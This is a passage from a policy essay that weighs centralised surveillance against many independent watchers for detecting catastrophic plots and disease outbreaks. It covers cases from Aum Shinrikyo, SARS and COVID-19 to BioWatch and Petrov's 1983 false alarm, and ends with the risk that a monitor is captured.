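The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal agency that had access to classified briefings, reached much the same conclusion in January 2014. It found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the telephone records had made a concrete difference to the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation. It also knew of none in which they had directly helped to discover an unknown plot. In seven years, the records had arguably helped to identify one unknown suspect, who was not planning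 an attack and whom the FBI might have found anyway.

The board found that the records provided extra leads about known suspects, though the FBI was mostly collecting the same information itself. The records also helped to show that some foreign plots had no American connection, which saved investigators time. Two of the five members dissented. Rappler quotes a statement in which one of them, Elisebeth Collins Cook, disagreed with the board's analysis of how well the programme worked.

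The British evidence is more favourable to bulk collection. Anderson (2016), in *Report of the Bulk Powers Review*, examined four kinds of bulk collection for the British government. He and his security-cleared team studied about 60 detailed cases and questioned some 85 intelligence officials, including about whether other methods would have worked. He concluded that three of the four had a proven operational case, and that the alternatives were often slower, less effective or more dangerous. He was not asked whether the benefits justified the intrusion. The intelligence agencies supplied the case studies, so they are good evidence that bulk collection sometimes succeeds, but not of how often it fails.

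The American and British findings conflict less than they appear to, because the two reviews covered different programmes. The American board assessed one database of domestic telephone records, used against terrorism. Anderson assessed a wider range of data, which the agencies also used against foreign spies, computer attacks and child abusers. British officers also used their records much more. MI5, the domestic security service, made 20,042 requests for bulk telephone data in 2015, whereas NSA analysts had been starting their searches from about 300 phone numbers a year.

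Defenders of central monitoring can fairly cite Anderson as evidence that a central agency detects some threats that others would miss. But the American programme covered nearly all of one kind of signal and apparently discovered no plots, so complete coverage is clearly not enough. The signal also has to be different when somebody is plotting, and a terrorist's phone records look much like anyone else's until an investigator suspects one of the numbers.

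### Aum Shinrikyo

Aum Shinrikyo is probably the closest any private group has come to the "small kills all" scenario. It had money, trained scientists and a leader who preached that the world was about to end. It also left many warning signs over more than five years.

In November 1989, members of the cult murdered Tsutsumi Sakamoto, a lawyer for followers' families, along with his wife and baby son. A cult badge was lying in their flat. One of the killers later anonymously sent the police a map showing where the baby's body was hidden, but the police searched and did not find it.

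In the summer of 1993, residents of Kameido, a district of Tokyo, complained of a foul smell from the Aum Shinrikyo cult's building. The cult refused to let health officials in, so the officials took a sample from outside and stored it. Scientists found anthrax bacteria in it only years later. The cult had used a harmless strain from an animal vaccine, and there is no record of anyone in the neighbourhood catching anthrax.

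In June 1994 the cult released sarin in the city of Matsumoto, and eight people eventually died. The police searched the home of Yoshiyuki Kono, who had called for help and whose wife was in a coma, and found chemicals. For months the police and the newspapers treated him as the main suspect, although he was innocent.

Less than two weeks after that attack, villagers near the cult's compound at Kamikuishiki, by Mount Fuji, complained of a strange smell, and plants there had withered. By November police scientists had found traces of sarin in soil from the area. A national newspaper published the discovery on New Year's Day 1995, and the cult quickly hid or destroyed much of the evidence. After linking the cult to a kidnapping in Tokyo, the police finally planned a large raid for 22 March. The cult expected the raid, and on 20 March it released sarin on the Tokyo subway, killing more than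 a dozen people and injuring thousands.

The neighbours noticed first, by smell. Without them the police might not have tested the soil, but the neighbours could not identify the smell. The case therefore supports having both many observers and a body that can collect complaints from different places, test samples and enter buildings. Japan had all of these capacities, but no one used them together in time. Separate prefectural police forces were responsible for Kamikuishiki, Matsumoto and Tokyo, officers were wary of acting against a registered religion, and making sarin was not yet a crime in itself.

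More distant central agencies did worse than the neighbours at spotting the threat. American intelligence paid almost no attention to the cult before the subway attack, although its members had shopped for equipment in the United States.

The case also weakens the hope that a catastrophe will follow failures from which others can learn. Aum tried several times to spread biological agents before it attacked the subway. No outsider recognised any of these attempts as a biological attack, and the cult's incompetence saved far more lives than detection did.

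### The clues of 2001

Several people noticed warning signs before the attacks of 11 September 2001. In July an FBI agent in Phoenix wrote to headquarters that a suspicious number of extremists were training at American flight schools, and recommended checking the schools. In August staff at a flight school in Minnesota called the FBI about Zacarias Moussaoui, who had little flying experience but wanted to learn to handle a jumbo jet. Agents arrested him the next day for overstaying his visa.

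The Minnesota agents wanted to search Moussaoui's computer, but FBI headquarters thought the evidence too weak to ask a court for a warrant. The officials handling the request had apparently not read the Phoenix memo. In late August the director of the CIA learned of Moussaoui's arrest, but there is no sign that the acting director of the FBI, whose agents had made the arrest, heard of it before the attacks.

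According to Strom and colleagues, the CIA also knew that two of the future hijackers had attended a meeting of terrorists in Malaysia and had travelled to the United States, but it did not tell the FBI in time. The CIA put the two men on a watchlist only in late August 2001, about 19 months after the meeting. In San Diego, the men had rented rooms from an FBI informant, who did not know what they were planning.

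This case strongly supports pooling, because the scattered clues were worth little unless somebody brought them together, but it gives weaker support to a single command. A single agency might have avoided the gap between the CIA and the FBI. But the FBI agents in Phoenix and Minnesota already reported to the same headquarters, which received both sets of clues and did not connect them. Nobody can be sure that connecting them would have stopped the attacks, and the Belfer Center brief warns that hindsight can reveal missed opportunities without showing that different decisions would have worked.

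The United States later created a National Counterterrorism Center to bring such information together, but it too missed a connection. In 2009 a Nigerian man told American officials that he was worried about his son's extremist views and possible travel to Yemen. The centre opened a file, but the son's name did not go on the main screening list because the information was not specific enough. Other analysts had fragments of information that would have identified him if someone had combined them. On Christmas Day he boarded a flight to Detroit with a bomb, which failed to explode properly, and other passengers overpowered him.

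Strom and colleagues interviewed 20 police officers, analysts and intelligence staff who handled reports of suspicious activity, and their answers suggest one way that pooling reports can fail. Local offices tended to pass on anything that might conceivably involve terrorism, which risked filling federal databases with useless reports. These offices rarely learned what became of a report, so they couldn't find out which kinds were useful. Staff at the top had plenty of information but little help in judging it.

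Plots whose clues need to be connected may also be less typical than the fame of the September 2001 attacks suggests. Links to other investigations or to intelligence files triggered the full investigation in only three of the 68 foiled plots, though others may be secret. In 31 cases the first clue was enough on its own, and in the rest investigators mostly had to follow it up. But a group planning a catastrophe would presumably try not to leave any single clue strong enough to expose it, so the careful plots of 2001 may be a better guide to such a group than the average plot.

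### Weapons programmes that states concealed

A state can hide a much larger project than a cult can, because it controls its borders and can punish anyone who talks. Before the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) regularly visited Iraq's nuclear centre at Tuwaitha. In practice they checked only what Iraq had declared, and they found the declared nuclear material in order. Meanwhile Iraq was secretly working on ways to enrich uranium for a bomb, partly in other buildings on the same site.

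Intelligence services with satellites did little better. American planners began the bombing campaign with two nuclear sites on their target list, but inspectors later identified more than twenty. One reason was that Iraq had revived electromagnetic separation, an enrichment method that the United States had used in the Second World War and then abandoned as inefficient, and that Western analysts did not expect anyone to use. After the Gulf War, an Iraqi defector described the programme, and inspectors photographed trucks carrying away huge metal discs, which a Manhattan Project veteran helped to identify.

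Nobody outside Iraq understood its nuclear weapons programme in time, so the case supports neither central monitoring nor many watchers. The analysts all overlooked an obsolete method of enriching uranium. Thousands of Iraqis worked on the programme, but they could be killed for talking about it. If Iraq had not invaded Kuwait and provoked a war, it might have had a bomb within a few years.

Before the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Western intelligence made the opposite mistake. An Iraqi engineer code-named Curveball lied to German intelligence, claiming that Iraq had mobile laboratories for making biological weapons. His claims reached American analysts in about a hundred separate reports, and the US secretary of state presented them to the UN Security Council as an eyewitness account. Pooling the reports without checking their source made one man's invention look like a large body of evidence.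 Insiders are often the best source on a secret programme, but anyone who relies on them also needs to be able to tell when they are lying.

Outsiders publicly exposed Iran's uranium-enrichment plant at Natanz before international inspectors visited it. In August 2002 an exile opposition group, the National Council of Resistance of Iran, told reporters in Washington that Iran was building a secret nuclear site there. The group thought the plant was for making reactor fuel. In December a small research group, the Institute for Science and International Security, published commercial satellite photographs and concluded that the plant was for enriching uranium. IAEA inspectors confirmed this when they visited in February 2003.

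But American intelligence was already watching Natanz when the exiles spoke, and had reportedly told the IAEA something about it. Some analysts suspect that an intelligence service gave the exiles their information. If so, secret services noticed first, and Natanz is evidence for central monitoring. The exiles made the matter public. This put pressure on Iran to answer questions, and it let independent analysts correct the exiles' mistake. Without the exiles, the services might have kept watching quietly for much longer, as they did for several years with a second enrichment plant, near Qom, before American, British and French leaders revealed it in 2009.

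The Soviet biological-weapons programme stayed hidden for longer. The Soviet Union joined the 1972 treaty banning such weapons and then greatly expanded its programme, much of it under a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Reports reached the émigré press within months, and Western governments became suspicious. But Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some prominent American scientists found that explanation plausible.

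Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in 1989 and described a programme far larger than Western intelligence had imagined. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy head, defected in 1992 and gave more detail. Without them, the West might have learned the programme's size only after the Soviet Union collapsed, if at all.

Tens of thousands of people had worked on the programme, but most saw only a small part of it, they risked prison if they spoke, and the government that could have stopped the work was running it. Satellites could photograph the buildings but not establish their purpose, because the same kind of equipment can make vaccines. The case counts against the idea that outside instruments can replace insiders. It also shows that having many insiders is no protection unless at least one of them can safely reach somebody who will listen.

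### Listening for nuclear tests

The network that monitors compliance with the treaty banning nuclear tests has a much better record. The treaty, which opened for signature in 1996, provides for 321 monitoring stations and 16 laboratories in 89 countries, and most of them are now working. Of the stations, 170 are designed to detect vibrations in the ground, 11 to detect sound in the oceans, 60 to detect very low-pitched sound in the air and 80 to collect radioactive particles. Half of those 80 are also meant to detect radioactive gases.

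Stations in many countries send their data to the International Data Centre in Vienna, which works out where and when each event happened. The centre shares the raw data and its own bulletins with the treaty's member states, but leaves each government to judge whether an event was a nuclear test. The organisation has almost no power to act, because it can't send inspectors to a suspicious site until the treaty is in force, and the treaty is not yet in force.

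North Korea has tested six nuclear devices since 2006. The table shows what the network recorded for four of them.

| Test | Seismic magnitude | Stations that detected it | Radioactive gas |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2006 | 4.1 | 22 | In Canada, about two weeks later |
| May 2009 | 4.5 | 61 | None |
| February 2013 | 4.9 | 96 | In Japan, 55 days later |
| September 2017 | 6.1 | More than 100 | No clear trace |

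The network was only partly built in 2006, and that explosion was probably smaller than a kiloton, less than a tenth the size of the Hiroshima bomb. The stations still detected it, and governments had the first automatic estimates within about two hours. Seismic waves can show that there was an explosion, but only radioactive material proves it was nuclear. The network found none after the 2009 explosion, so in principle North Korea could have set off several thousand tonnes of ordinary explosives, though hardly anyone thought it had.

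The world would have known about these tests without the network, because several governments and many universities have their own seismometers and North Korea announced each test. The network's main contribution was evidence that any member government could examine without trusting American or Chinese intelligence. The tests are also weak evidence of how the network would perform against a state that tried to muffle a small explosion in a large underground cavity.

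Outside scientists have also used open data to correct a false alarm. In August 1997, American officials suspected that Russia had secretly tested a nuclear weapon at its test site on the Arctic island of Novaya Zemlya, where there had been activity. Seismologists outside the government used recordings from several countries to place the seismic event under the sea, roughly 130 kilometres from the site, and argued that it was an earthquake. By November a panel advising the CIA had agreed that it was not a nuclear explosion. The officials had relied partly on their existing suspicions about the site. Outsiders could challenge them because both groups had much of the same seismic data.

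The test-ban network is good evidence for pooling data centrally and letting many analysts judge it. It is much weaker evidence that a similar system could find somebody making a pathogen. A nuclear explosion shakes the ground thousands of kilometres away. Earthquakes are the main source of confusion, and make up most of the tens of thousands of events the network records each year. But the seismic waves usually show which is which, because an explosion pushes outward in all directions while an earthquake makes rock slide along a fault.

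A small biological laboratory sends out no such signal. Even with sensors on every building, a dangerous laboratory might look the same as thousands of harmless ones until something escaped.

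## Who detected disease outbreaks first

Once a pathogen escapes, people fall ill, and somebody may notice. News of the outbreak can then reach the World Health Organization (WHO), the UN's health agency, by two routes. In official reporting, a clinic tells the local health office, which tells the ministry, which tells WHO. In open-source detection, people outside that chain search news articles, doctors' messages and rumours for signs of unusual illness.

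ProMED, an email list that began in 1994, publishes reports from readers and the press after specialists check them. WHO and the Canadian government jointly started the Global Public Health Intelligence Network (GPHIN) in 1997. Its software searched news services every 15 minutes and analysts reviewed what it found, about 4,000 articles a day (Keller, Blench and colleagues, 2009, *Use of Unstructured Event-Based Reports for Global Infectious Disease Surveillance*). WHO's own system, Epidemic Intelligence from Open Sources (EIOS), dates from 2017 and monitors around 15,000 public sources.

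Open-source detection can be part of central monitoring. A government runs GPHIN and WHO runs EIOS, and both systems collect in one place what many unconnected people have noticed.

WHO analysts then check whether a report is true by comparing it with other evidence and past trends, then asking an office in the country concerned to verify it (Hamblion, Saad and colleagues, 2023, *Global public health intelligence*). International rules in force since 2007 let WHO ask for verification based on unofficial reports and require governments to reply within 24 hours.

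### How often informal sources are first

GPHIN was the first to detect 56 per cent of the 578 outbreaks that WHO verified between July 1998 and August 2001, according to Keller and colleagues, some of whom worked on the system. Another commonly cited figure is that informal sources are the first to identify 65 per cent of the outbreaks WHO recognises.

Mondor, Brownstein and colleagues (2012), in *Timeliness of Nongovernmental versus Governmental Global Outbreak Communications*, could not reproduce that figure. They traced who first made 266 outbreaks public between 1996 and 2009, and credited governments with 61 per cent and nongovernmental sources with 39 per cent. Nongovernmental sources typically took 23 days from the start of an outbreak and governments took 33, but the difference could be due to chance. The studies probably disagree partly because they define "first" differently. If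 a newspaper quotes a district health officer and GPHIN forwards the article to WHO, GPHIN was the first to tell WHO even though a government official had already spoken publicly.

*Comparing timeliness, content, and disease severity* (Bahk, Scales and colleagues, 2015) covers outbreaks from the second half of 2012. Informal sources were first in 70 per cent of 111 outbreaks, but their median lead across all 111 was only 1.26 days. Bahk and colleagues had started with 170 outbreaks from official websites and feeds and dropped the 59 for which they found no informal report, so informal sources were first in about 46 per cent of the original 170. On the other hand, the method is biased against informal sources because it leaves out any outbreak that officials never mentioned.

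Earlier studies found gaps of 16, 10 and 4 days. They used different methods, so the size of the decline is uncertain, but governments seem to have become faster. If infections double every five days, a 16-day delay multiplies the number of people infected by about nine, whereas a delay of 1.26 days raises it by about 19 per cent.

*Event-based surveillance in Republic of Korea* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports that South Korean officials using EIOS found 425 outbreak events in 99,945 news articles, or one for every 235 articles. They found eight of these events an average of 20 days before WHO listed them, although WHO may already have known about some of them and still been checking.

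Open sources can also improve official reporting. PAHO (2025), WHO's regional office for the Americas, studied 17 countries whose officials it had trained to use EIOS. In the year after training, the share of events that national authorities detected first rose from 68 to 85 per cent. This is only moderate evidence that EIOS caused the rise, because the countries that often used EIOS may have been improving their health services anyway.

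### SARS

Severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS) is a form of pneumonia that killed 774 people in 2002 and 2003. The first known patient fell ill on 16 November 2002 in Guangdong, a province in southern China. The political scientist Yanzhong Huang writes in a chapter of the Institute of Medicine's *Learning from SARS* (2004) that Chinese health workers had noticed the disease by mid-December. On 27 January 2003 a team of experts sent the provincial health bureau a report marked "top secret", but nobody authorized to open it was available for three days. The bureau then sent hospitals a bulletin, but most of their staff were on holiday for the Chinese New Year.

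Chinese law made any outbreak a state secret until the health ministry announced it. Doctors and journalists who spoke about one before then risked prosecution, and Guangdong's health officials could not discuss the report with other provinces or with neighbouring Hong Kong. On 8 February people in Guangzhou, the provincial capital, began texting one another about a "deadly flu". On 10 February an American doctor asked on ProMED whether anyone could confirm a rumour of deaths and closed hospitals there. An acquaintance had seen the rumour in an online chat room. The next day provincial officials announced 305 cases. *Epidemiologic Clues to SARS Origin in China* (Xu, He and colleagues, 2004) puts the peak of Guangdong's epidemic in the first week of February, so the public heard about it after the peak.

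Accounts conflict on who knew about SARS earlier. Huang believes the health ministry knew in January, because its experts reached Guangzhou on 20 January. *China's Engagement with Global Health Diplomacy* gives 8 February as the date Guangdong informed the central government. Both may be right if the ministry's experts knew before the province formally reported. Keller and colleagues write that GPHIN detected an unusual respiratory illness in Guangdong and told the authorities as early as 27 November. But according to *Potential Maternal and Infant Outcomes from Coronavirus 2019-nCoV (SARS-CoV-2) Infecting Pregnant Women*, GPHIN picked up the Chinese-language reports and nobody translated them. Very few people are known to have had SARS by late November, so the reports may have been about ordinary influenza.

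On 23 February the provincial propaganda bureau stopped the press from covering the outbreak. City officials in Beijing hid the number of cases there from the Party's leaders. Sixteen of the capital's 175 hospitals belonged to the army and withheld their figures from the health ministry until mid-April. On 2 April a meeting chaired by the premier declared SARS "under effective control". Jiang Yanyong, a retired army surgeon, emailed two television stations to accuse the health minister of lying. Neither followed up, but *Time* magazine published the story on 9 April, and the minister lost his job within two weeks.

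This is evidence against the claim that central monitoring detects what others miss. Its defenders can fairly reply that China was not centralised enough, since the ministry could not command the army's hospitals or overrule a province. But letting only one body judge the cause also did damage. Only the national disease-control centre could legally hold samples of the virus, so scientists from other government organisations came back from Guangdong without any. The centre's chief virologist examined two samples and on 18 February wrongly announced that the cause was chlamydia, a kind of bacterium.

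### Wuhan

After SARS, China spent 700 million yuan on an electronic network that let hospitals report directly to the national disease-control centre. According to *How should the law respond to emerging infectious diseases*, the network covered 98 per cent of medical institutions above county level. Hospitals had to report a serious disease of unknown cause within two hours. If the problem in 2003 was that reports passed through too many layers between doctors and the capital, the network should have fixed it.

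The next test of disease detection was the COVID-19 outbreak in Wuhan, a city of 11 million people in central China. Most of the dates below come from *COVID-19 and China*, a chronology the Congressional Research Service wrote for the US Congress.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 December 2019 | Zhang Jixian, a hospital doctor, sees unusual lung scans from a couple and their son |
| 27 December | Her hospital reports four cases to the local disease-control centre |
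| 30 December | The city's health commission sends hospitals two urgent notices, which leak online within minutes |
| 31 December | A Chinese news site reports the notices, ProMED posts a machine translation, and the commission announces 27 cases |
| 3 January 2020 | Police reprimand Li Wenliang, a doctor who had warned colleagues in an online chat |
| 11 January | Scientists in Shanghai publish the genome of the virus |
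| 20 January | China confirms that the virus passes between people |
| 23 January | Wuhan stops public transport and bars residents from leaving |

A doctor, rather than the electronic network, raised the alarm about COVID-19 in Wuhan. *Identifying the outbreak signal of COVID-19* explains that the network relied on confirmed cases, and a hospital can't easily confirm a disease that nobody has identified. The doctor, Zhang Jixian, had examined suspected SARS patients in 2003, and Li, Cui and Zhang (2020), in *Who Was the First Doctor to Report the COVID-19 Outbreak in Wuhan*, credit that experience with making her suspicious. She reported through the official channel, which worked for the first few days.

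The open-source networks were fast, but they depended on leaked official information. ProMED posted a translation of a news story about two government notices. Before the leak, the networks had almost nothing to find. *Using Open-Source Intelligence to Detect Early Signals of COVID-19 in China* describes a search that found 11 reports of pneumonia in the last three months of 2019, compared with 12 in the same months of 2018.

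WHO has given more than one account of how it learned of the outbreak. In its first formal statement, it said only that its China office "was informed" on 31 December. In April 2020 Michael Ryan, its head of emergencies, said headquarters had learned of the outbreak from ProMED. According to a later WHO chronology, reported by Dawn, the China office found a statement on the Wuhan commission's website, and headquarters picked up the ProMED report the same day. International rules required the Chinese government to volunteer the news, but it does not do so in any of these accounts.

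The first report on ProMED came 86 days after the first known patient fell ill with SARS, and about 23 days after for COVID-19, if the first patient in Wuhan fell ill on 8 December (some evidence suggests 1 December). The new reporting system and smartphones may each explain part of the shorter delay.

Chinese authorities then suppressed information about what was causing the outbreak and how it spread. The Chinese news organisation Caixin reported that one company had sequenced the virus by 26 December. Government laboratories had done so by 2 or 3 January, though China's official timeline gives 7 January for the national centre. The rest of the world had no sequence until the Shanghai team published its own on 11 January. Ciuriak argues in *Who Knew What When* that enough information had spread abroad by 31 December for every government to take precautions. Taiwan began checking passengers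 from Wuhan that day. But most governments were not going to restrict travel over 27 cases of pneumonia, and China did not confirm for another three weeks that people were infecting one another, which was the strongest reason for restrictions.

GPHIN stopped sending alerts in 2019, after Canadian health managers began to require approval from senior officials. Its analysts noticed the news from Wuhan on the night of 30 December and put it in a daily report for Canadian officials, but GPHIN sent no international alert. ProMED did not answer to a ministry, but it had little money, and in 2023 some of its moderators stopped work over unpaid wages.

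### A flu study in Seattle

In the United States, federal rules stopped people from looking for COVID-19. The Seattle Flu Study had been collecting nasal swabs from people with coughs and fevers since 2018. It had more than 19,000 before the pandemic and could easily have tested new ones for the virus.

Helen Chu, an infectious-disease specialist who helped lead the study, asked for permission in February 2020. According to a *New York Times* account reprinted in the Las Vegas Sun, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) referred her to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The FDA could not approve the test because the study's laboratory was not certified for clinical work, and certification could take months. Officials were also concerned about privacy because volunteers had given their swabs for influenza research.

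Chu's team began testing for the virus without permission on 25 February. It soon found the virus in a swab taken from a local teenager on 24 February, who was one of the first known cases of spread within the United States. Emergency departments in 14 counties with early local cases recorded no clear rise in COVID-like illness before 28 February.

The federal government had thought of the same method. On 14 February, the CDC planned to look for COVID-19 through existing flu surveillance in five cities, including Seattle (Schnirring, 2020, in *CDC*). But public laboratories depended on a test designed by the CDC, and many of the first kits did not work. Few other laboratories were allowed to use their own tests, so one faulty component became a single point of failure and delayed testing in much of the country.

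The rules were meant to prevent wrong results, which can send a healthy person into quarantine or a sick one back to work. Regulators continued to apply them, and FDAnews' *Regulatory Issues Freeze Bill Gates-Backed COVID-19 Study* reports that the project's successor later paused its home testing at the FDA's request. Letting research laboratories screen samples and send any positives to a certified laboratory would have kept most of the protection and revealed the outbreak sooner.

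### BioWatch

BioWatch, a federal network that has sampled the air in American cities since 2003, is the closest thing to a central alarm for germ warfare. Machines in more than 30 metropolitan areas draw air through filters, which technicians collect and take to public laboratories. GAO, the auditing agency of the US Congress, found in 2012 that confirming a pathogen could take 12 to 36 hours.

BioWatch had cost about $1 billion by 2012, according to the Los Angeles Times (2012). An automated replacement would have cost an estimated $3.1 billion over its first five years, but its prototypes performed poorly and the government cancelled it in 2014.

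From 2003 to 2014 the network reported dangerous germs 149 times, and every report was mistaken. To whoever had to decide whether to hand out antibiotics, these were false alarms. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. system to detect bioterrorism can't be counted on, government watchdog finds* (2015) reports that Department of Homeland Security officials denied they were false positives, because the machines had found something in the air, such as a harmless relative of the bacterium that causes tularemia.

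BioWatch monitored 30 cities for 12 years, or about 131,000 city-days, and raised a false alarm on about one in 880 of them. That rate would be quite good if attacks were common, but there were none of the kind it was built to detect. All its alarms were therefore false, and local officials learned to wait for other evidence.

Nobody knows how often BioWatch would miss a real attack. The Department of Homeland Security wants it to detect attacks large enough to cause 10,000 casualties. In 2015 GAO found that the department lacked reliable information about whether it could, and recommended against upgrading it until the department had that information. GAO later closed its recommendation as not implemented. If the programme had been more open, outsiders could have tested the claims made for it much earlier, though it might not have detected anything more.

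### What a rumour cannot settle

A mailing list can spread a report that people are dying in Guangzhou, but it can't diagnose the disease. In March 2003 WHO brought together 11 laboratories in nine countries to find the cause of SARS. They compared samples and microscope images every day through a secure website, and within about a month WHO announced that the cause was a new coronavirus. WHO chose the members and ran the website, but it did not tell the laboratories what to conclude. If one laboratory had made the mistake of blaming chlamydia, the other ten could have corrected it.

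Comparing outbreaks between countries also requires a central place to collect reports. In February 2003 a doctor from Guangzhou stayed on the ninth floor of the Metropole Hotel in Hong Kong and infected at least seven people, including visitors from Singapore, Vietnam and Canada. A hospital in Toronto could not have known that its patient's mother had stayed on the same floor as a patient in Hanoi. Singapore told Hong Kong on 8 March that three of its patients had all stayed at the hotel, but *The role of the hotel industry in the response to emerging epidemics* recounts that investigators linked the hotel to Hong Kong's own outbreak only on 19 March. Countries also need shared definitions, because they can't compare their counts if one includes every case of pneumonia and the other only those with a positive test.

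Open sources also leave gaps where few people publish online. *Event-based surveillance in the WHO African region* found that before COVID-19, only 11 of the region's countries monitored the media for outbreaks. Where online reports are scarce, clinics and laboratories have to do more of the detecting, and they need funding to do it.

The central part of this system now has better tools but less support. WHO launched a second version of EIOS in October 2025 that makes more use of artificial intelligence. According to EMPHNET's *WHO upgrades its public health intelligence system to boost global health security*, more than 110 countries and about 30 organisations use EIOS. But WHO's members cut its planned budget for 2026 and 2027 by about a fifth, and the United States, long its largest funder, left the organisation in January 2026. American officials can still read ProMED, but they may find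 it harder to get what follows an early report, such as WHO's confidential assessments and samples from other countries.

### Sewage and aircraft

Sequencing could find an outbreak before any doctor notices it. Infected people shed the pathogen's genetic material into sewage, often before they feel ill, and laboratories can look for it. Most wastewater programmes test for a list of known pathogens. A broader method, metagenomic sequencing, reads fragments of all the genetic material in a sample, so it can in principle detect a pathogen nobody has seen before. But only a tiny fraction of the fragments may come from the pathogen, and finding them takes a lot of sequencing.

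The CDC runs a national wastewater monitoring system, set up in 2020, and a programme that samples international travellers. Volunteers swab their noses after landing at several American airports, and laboratories also test wastewater from aircraft. The traveller programme found one variant of the COVID-19 virus 43 days before anyone else in the United States reported it, and in spring 2025 it found another, NB.1.8.1, in people arriving from abroad. Laboratories were already looking for the COVID-19 virus, so these findings are weak evidence about whether the programme would detect an unknown virus. In 2025 the Trump administration proposed cutting the wastewater system's funding from about $125 million a year to $25 million.

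*Quantitatively assessing early detection strategies for mitigating COVID-19 and future pandemics* uses a computer model to estimate when monitoring systems would have detected COVID-19 in Wuhan. About 3,400 people had caught the virus by the time the city's doctors detected it. Routine testing of hospital patients would have found it about three days earlier, at around 2,300 infections. Wastewater monitoring would not have been any faster, because a few thousand infections are hard to detect in the sewage of so large a city. Sampling air travellers did not help in most of the modelled scenarios.

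Wastewater monitoring works better in small districts and against infections such as polio and HIV, which can spread widely before many people fall ill.

### Detecting a release and preventing one

A competent attacker might also want silent spread. Suppose that infections double every five days, that people pass the pathogen on before they have symptoms, and that doctors raise the alarm at the fiftieth patient. By then, about 100 people have been infected if symptoms take five days to appear, 3,200 if they take 30 days, and about 205,000 if they take 60 days. An attacker who could choose the incubation period could largely determine how late doctors noticed the outbreak, so doctors' good record against natural outbreaks may not carry over to engineered ones. Sequencing is more promising here because it doesn't depend on symptoms.

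But even perfect outbreak detection would begin only after a pathogen had been released. Bostrom's argument requires somebody to intercept every attempt, so by that standard an outbreak counts as a failure even if doctors notice the first patient. Early detection can still save many lives if people can act on the warning, for example by isolating patients, handing out masks or starting work on a vaccine. The first fully tested COVID-19 vaccines arrived about 11 months after the virus's genome was published. If a pathogen spread as fast as COVID-19 and killed most of the people it infected, a few days' warning would help much less without protective equipment already in storage.

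The anthrax letters of 2001 show the difference between detecting an attack and stopping the attacker. Somebody posted the first letters in September. An alert hospital doctor in Florida recognised inhalational anthrax in a patient, and officials announced the case on 4 October. Letters to two US senators were postmarked 9 October, five days later. Five people died, and the FBI took almost seven years to name a suspect. Anthrax does not spread from person to person. Recognising it let doctors treat others who had been exposed, but did not stop the second mailing.

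Stopping an attacker beforehand depends on different observers, such as a colleague who notices missing samples or a company that checks DNA orders. Few of the people who first noticed SARS or COVID-19 were in a position to see such signs.

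## When the monitor itself is the danger

Stopping an attacker before he strikes requires somebody with the power to watch people closely and intervene. That power could itself cause a catastrophe if its holder acts on a false alarm or if the wrong person gets it. A fair comparison between central monitoring and many watchers has to include these risks.

### Petrov's five missiles

Early on 26 September 1983, Stanislav Petrov was in charge of a bunker near Moscow that received data from the Soviet Union's new early-warning satellites. The computers reported that the United States had launched one missile, then four more, and rated the warning as highly reliable. A mistake was especially dangerous then because a Soviet fighter had shot down a South Korean airliner less than four weeks earlier, killing 269 people, and some Soviet leaders seriously feared an American attack.

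Petrov told his superiors that the alarm was false. He later explained that he expected a real first strike to involve hundreds of missiles, since five would have left the Soviet Union able to destroy the United States in return. He also distrusted the satellites, and the operators who checked their pictures saw no missiles. Ground radar showed nothing either, though real missiles would still have been below its horizon. He put the odds of a false alarm at about 50-50. Investigators later concluded that the satellites had mistaken sunlight on high clouds for missile exhaust.

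Foresight Institute credits Petrov with preventing an all-out nuclear war, but specialists disagree about how much his decision mattered. His job was to inform the people who could launch missiles. Pavel Podvig, who studies Russian nuclear forces, has argued that Soviet commanders would not have launched on satellite data alone and would have waited for the radar, which would have shown within minutes that nothing was coming. Bruce Blair, a former American missile officer who became a critic of nuclear policy, thought that leaders who expected an attack and had only minutes to decide might well have retaliated. Petrov probably stopped the alarm at the first of several checks, and nobody knows how well the others would have worked.

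On either view, the danger came from connecting a detector to weapons that could kill hundreds of millions of people. An officer in Bostrom's Panopticon who misread a video feed would usually send a patrol to the wrong house. But Bostrom suggests that a global institution could keep nuclear weapons in case a state tried to rebuild a secret arsenal. A false report of such an arsenal could be as dangerous as the one in 1983. If the institution received one false report every ten years, and its officers correctly dismissed 99 out of 100, the yearly chance of a mistaken nuclear attack would still be 0.1 per cent.

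Automation could replace the officers. Foresight Institute points out that a human soldier can refuse an order that seems wrong, whereas a machine will carry it out unless someone designs it to refuse. Adding that ability takes longer, so the first machines that states use may well lack it.

### Who ends up in charge

In the Foresight Institute chapter, Allison Duettmann, Mark Miller and Christine Peterson argue that a position of great power attracts people who want power, and that the competition for it gets fiercer as the power grows. Some of the people in a world government might also be as malicious as the plotters it was looking for, and its weapons would let them do far more harm.

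A central monitor would be dangerous even under honest leaders, because whoever wanted their power would try to bribe, blackmail or overthrow them. The chapter gives Google as a small-scale example. Its employees believed in the company's motto, "Don't be evil", but they let it collect an enormous number of unencrypted emails in one place. Without first having to corrupt Google's staff, a foreign state hacked the company and the American government used secret legal demands to obtain customers' information.

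Before the Second World War, Dutch towns kept careful population registers for ordinary administration, which included each resident's religion. After Germany invaded in 1940, the occupiers used the registers to find Jews. About three-quarters of the country's roughly 140,000 Jews died, a much higher share than in Belgium or France. Historians give several reasons for the difference, and the registers are only one of them. But members of the Dutch resistance thought the records were so dangerous that they blew up the Amsterdam registry in 1943.

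The Dutch officials had not intended any of this, so Bostrom's phrase "turnkey totalitarianism" fairly describes the risk. He quotes the writer Julian Sanchez, who imagines a law that puts a camera in every home but lets the police switch it on only with a warrant. The police might obey the law for many years, but somebody who came to power later could ignore it. Sanchez adds that this person need not be malicious, since panic or misplaced confidence in their own judgement could have the same effect.

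The longer a monitor exists, the more likely it is to be captured. Suppose a monitor gets a new head every ten years, and each has a 1 per cent chance of being someone who would turn it against the public. The chance of getting at least one such person is about 10 per cent over a century and nearly 40 per cent over five centuries.

### Could a tyranny last for ever?

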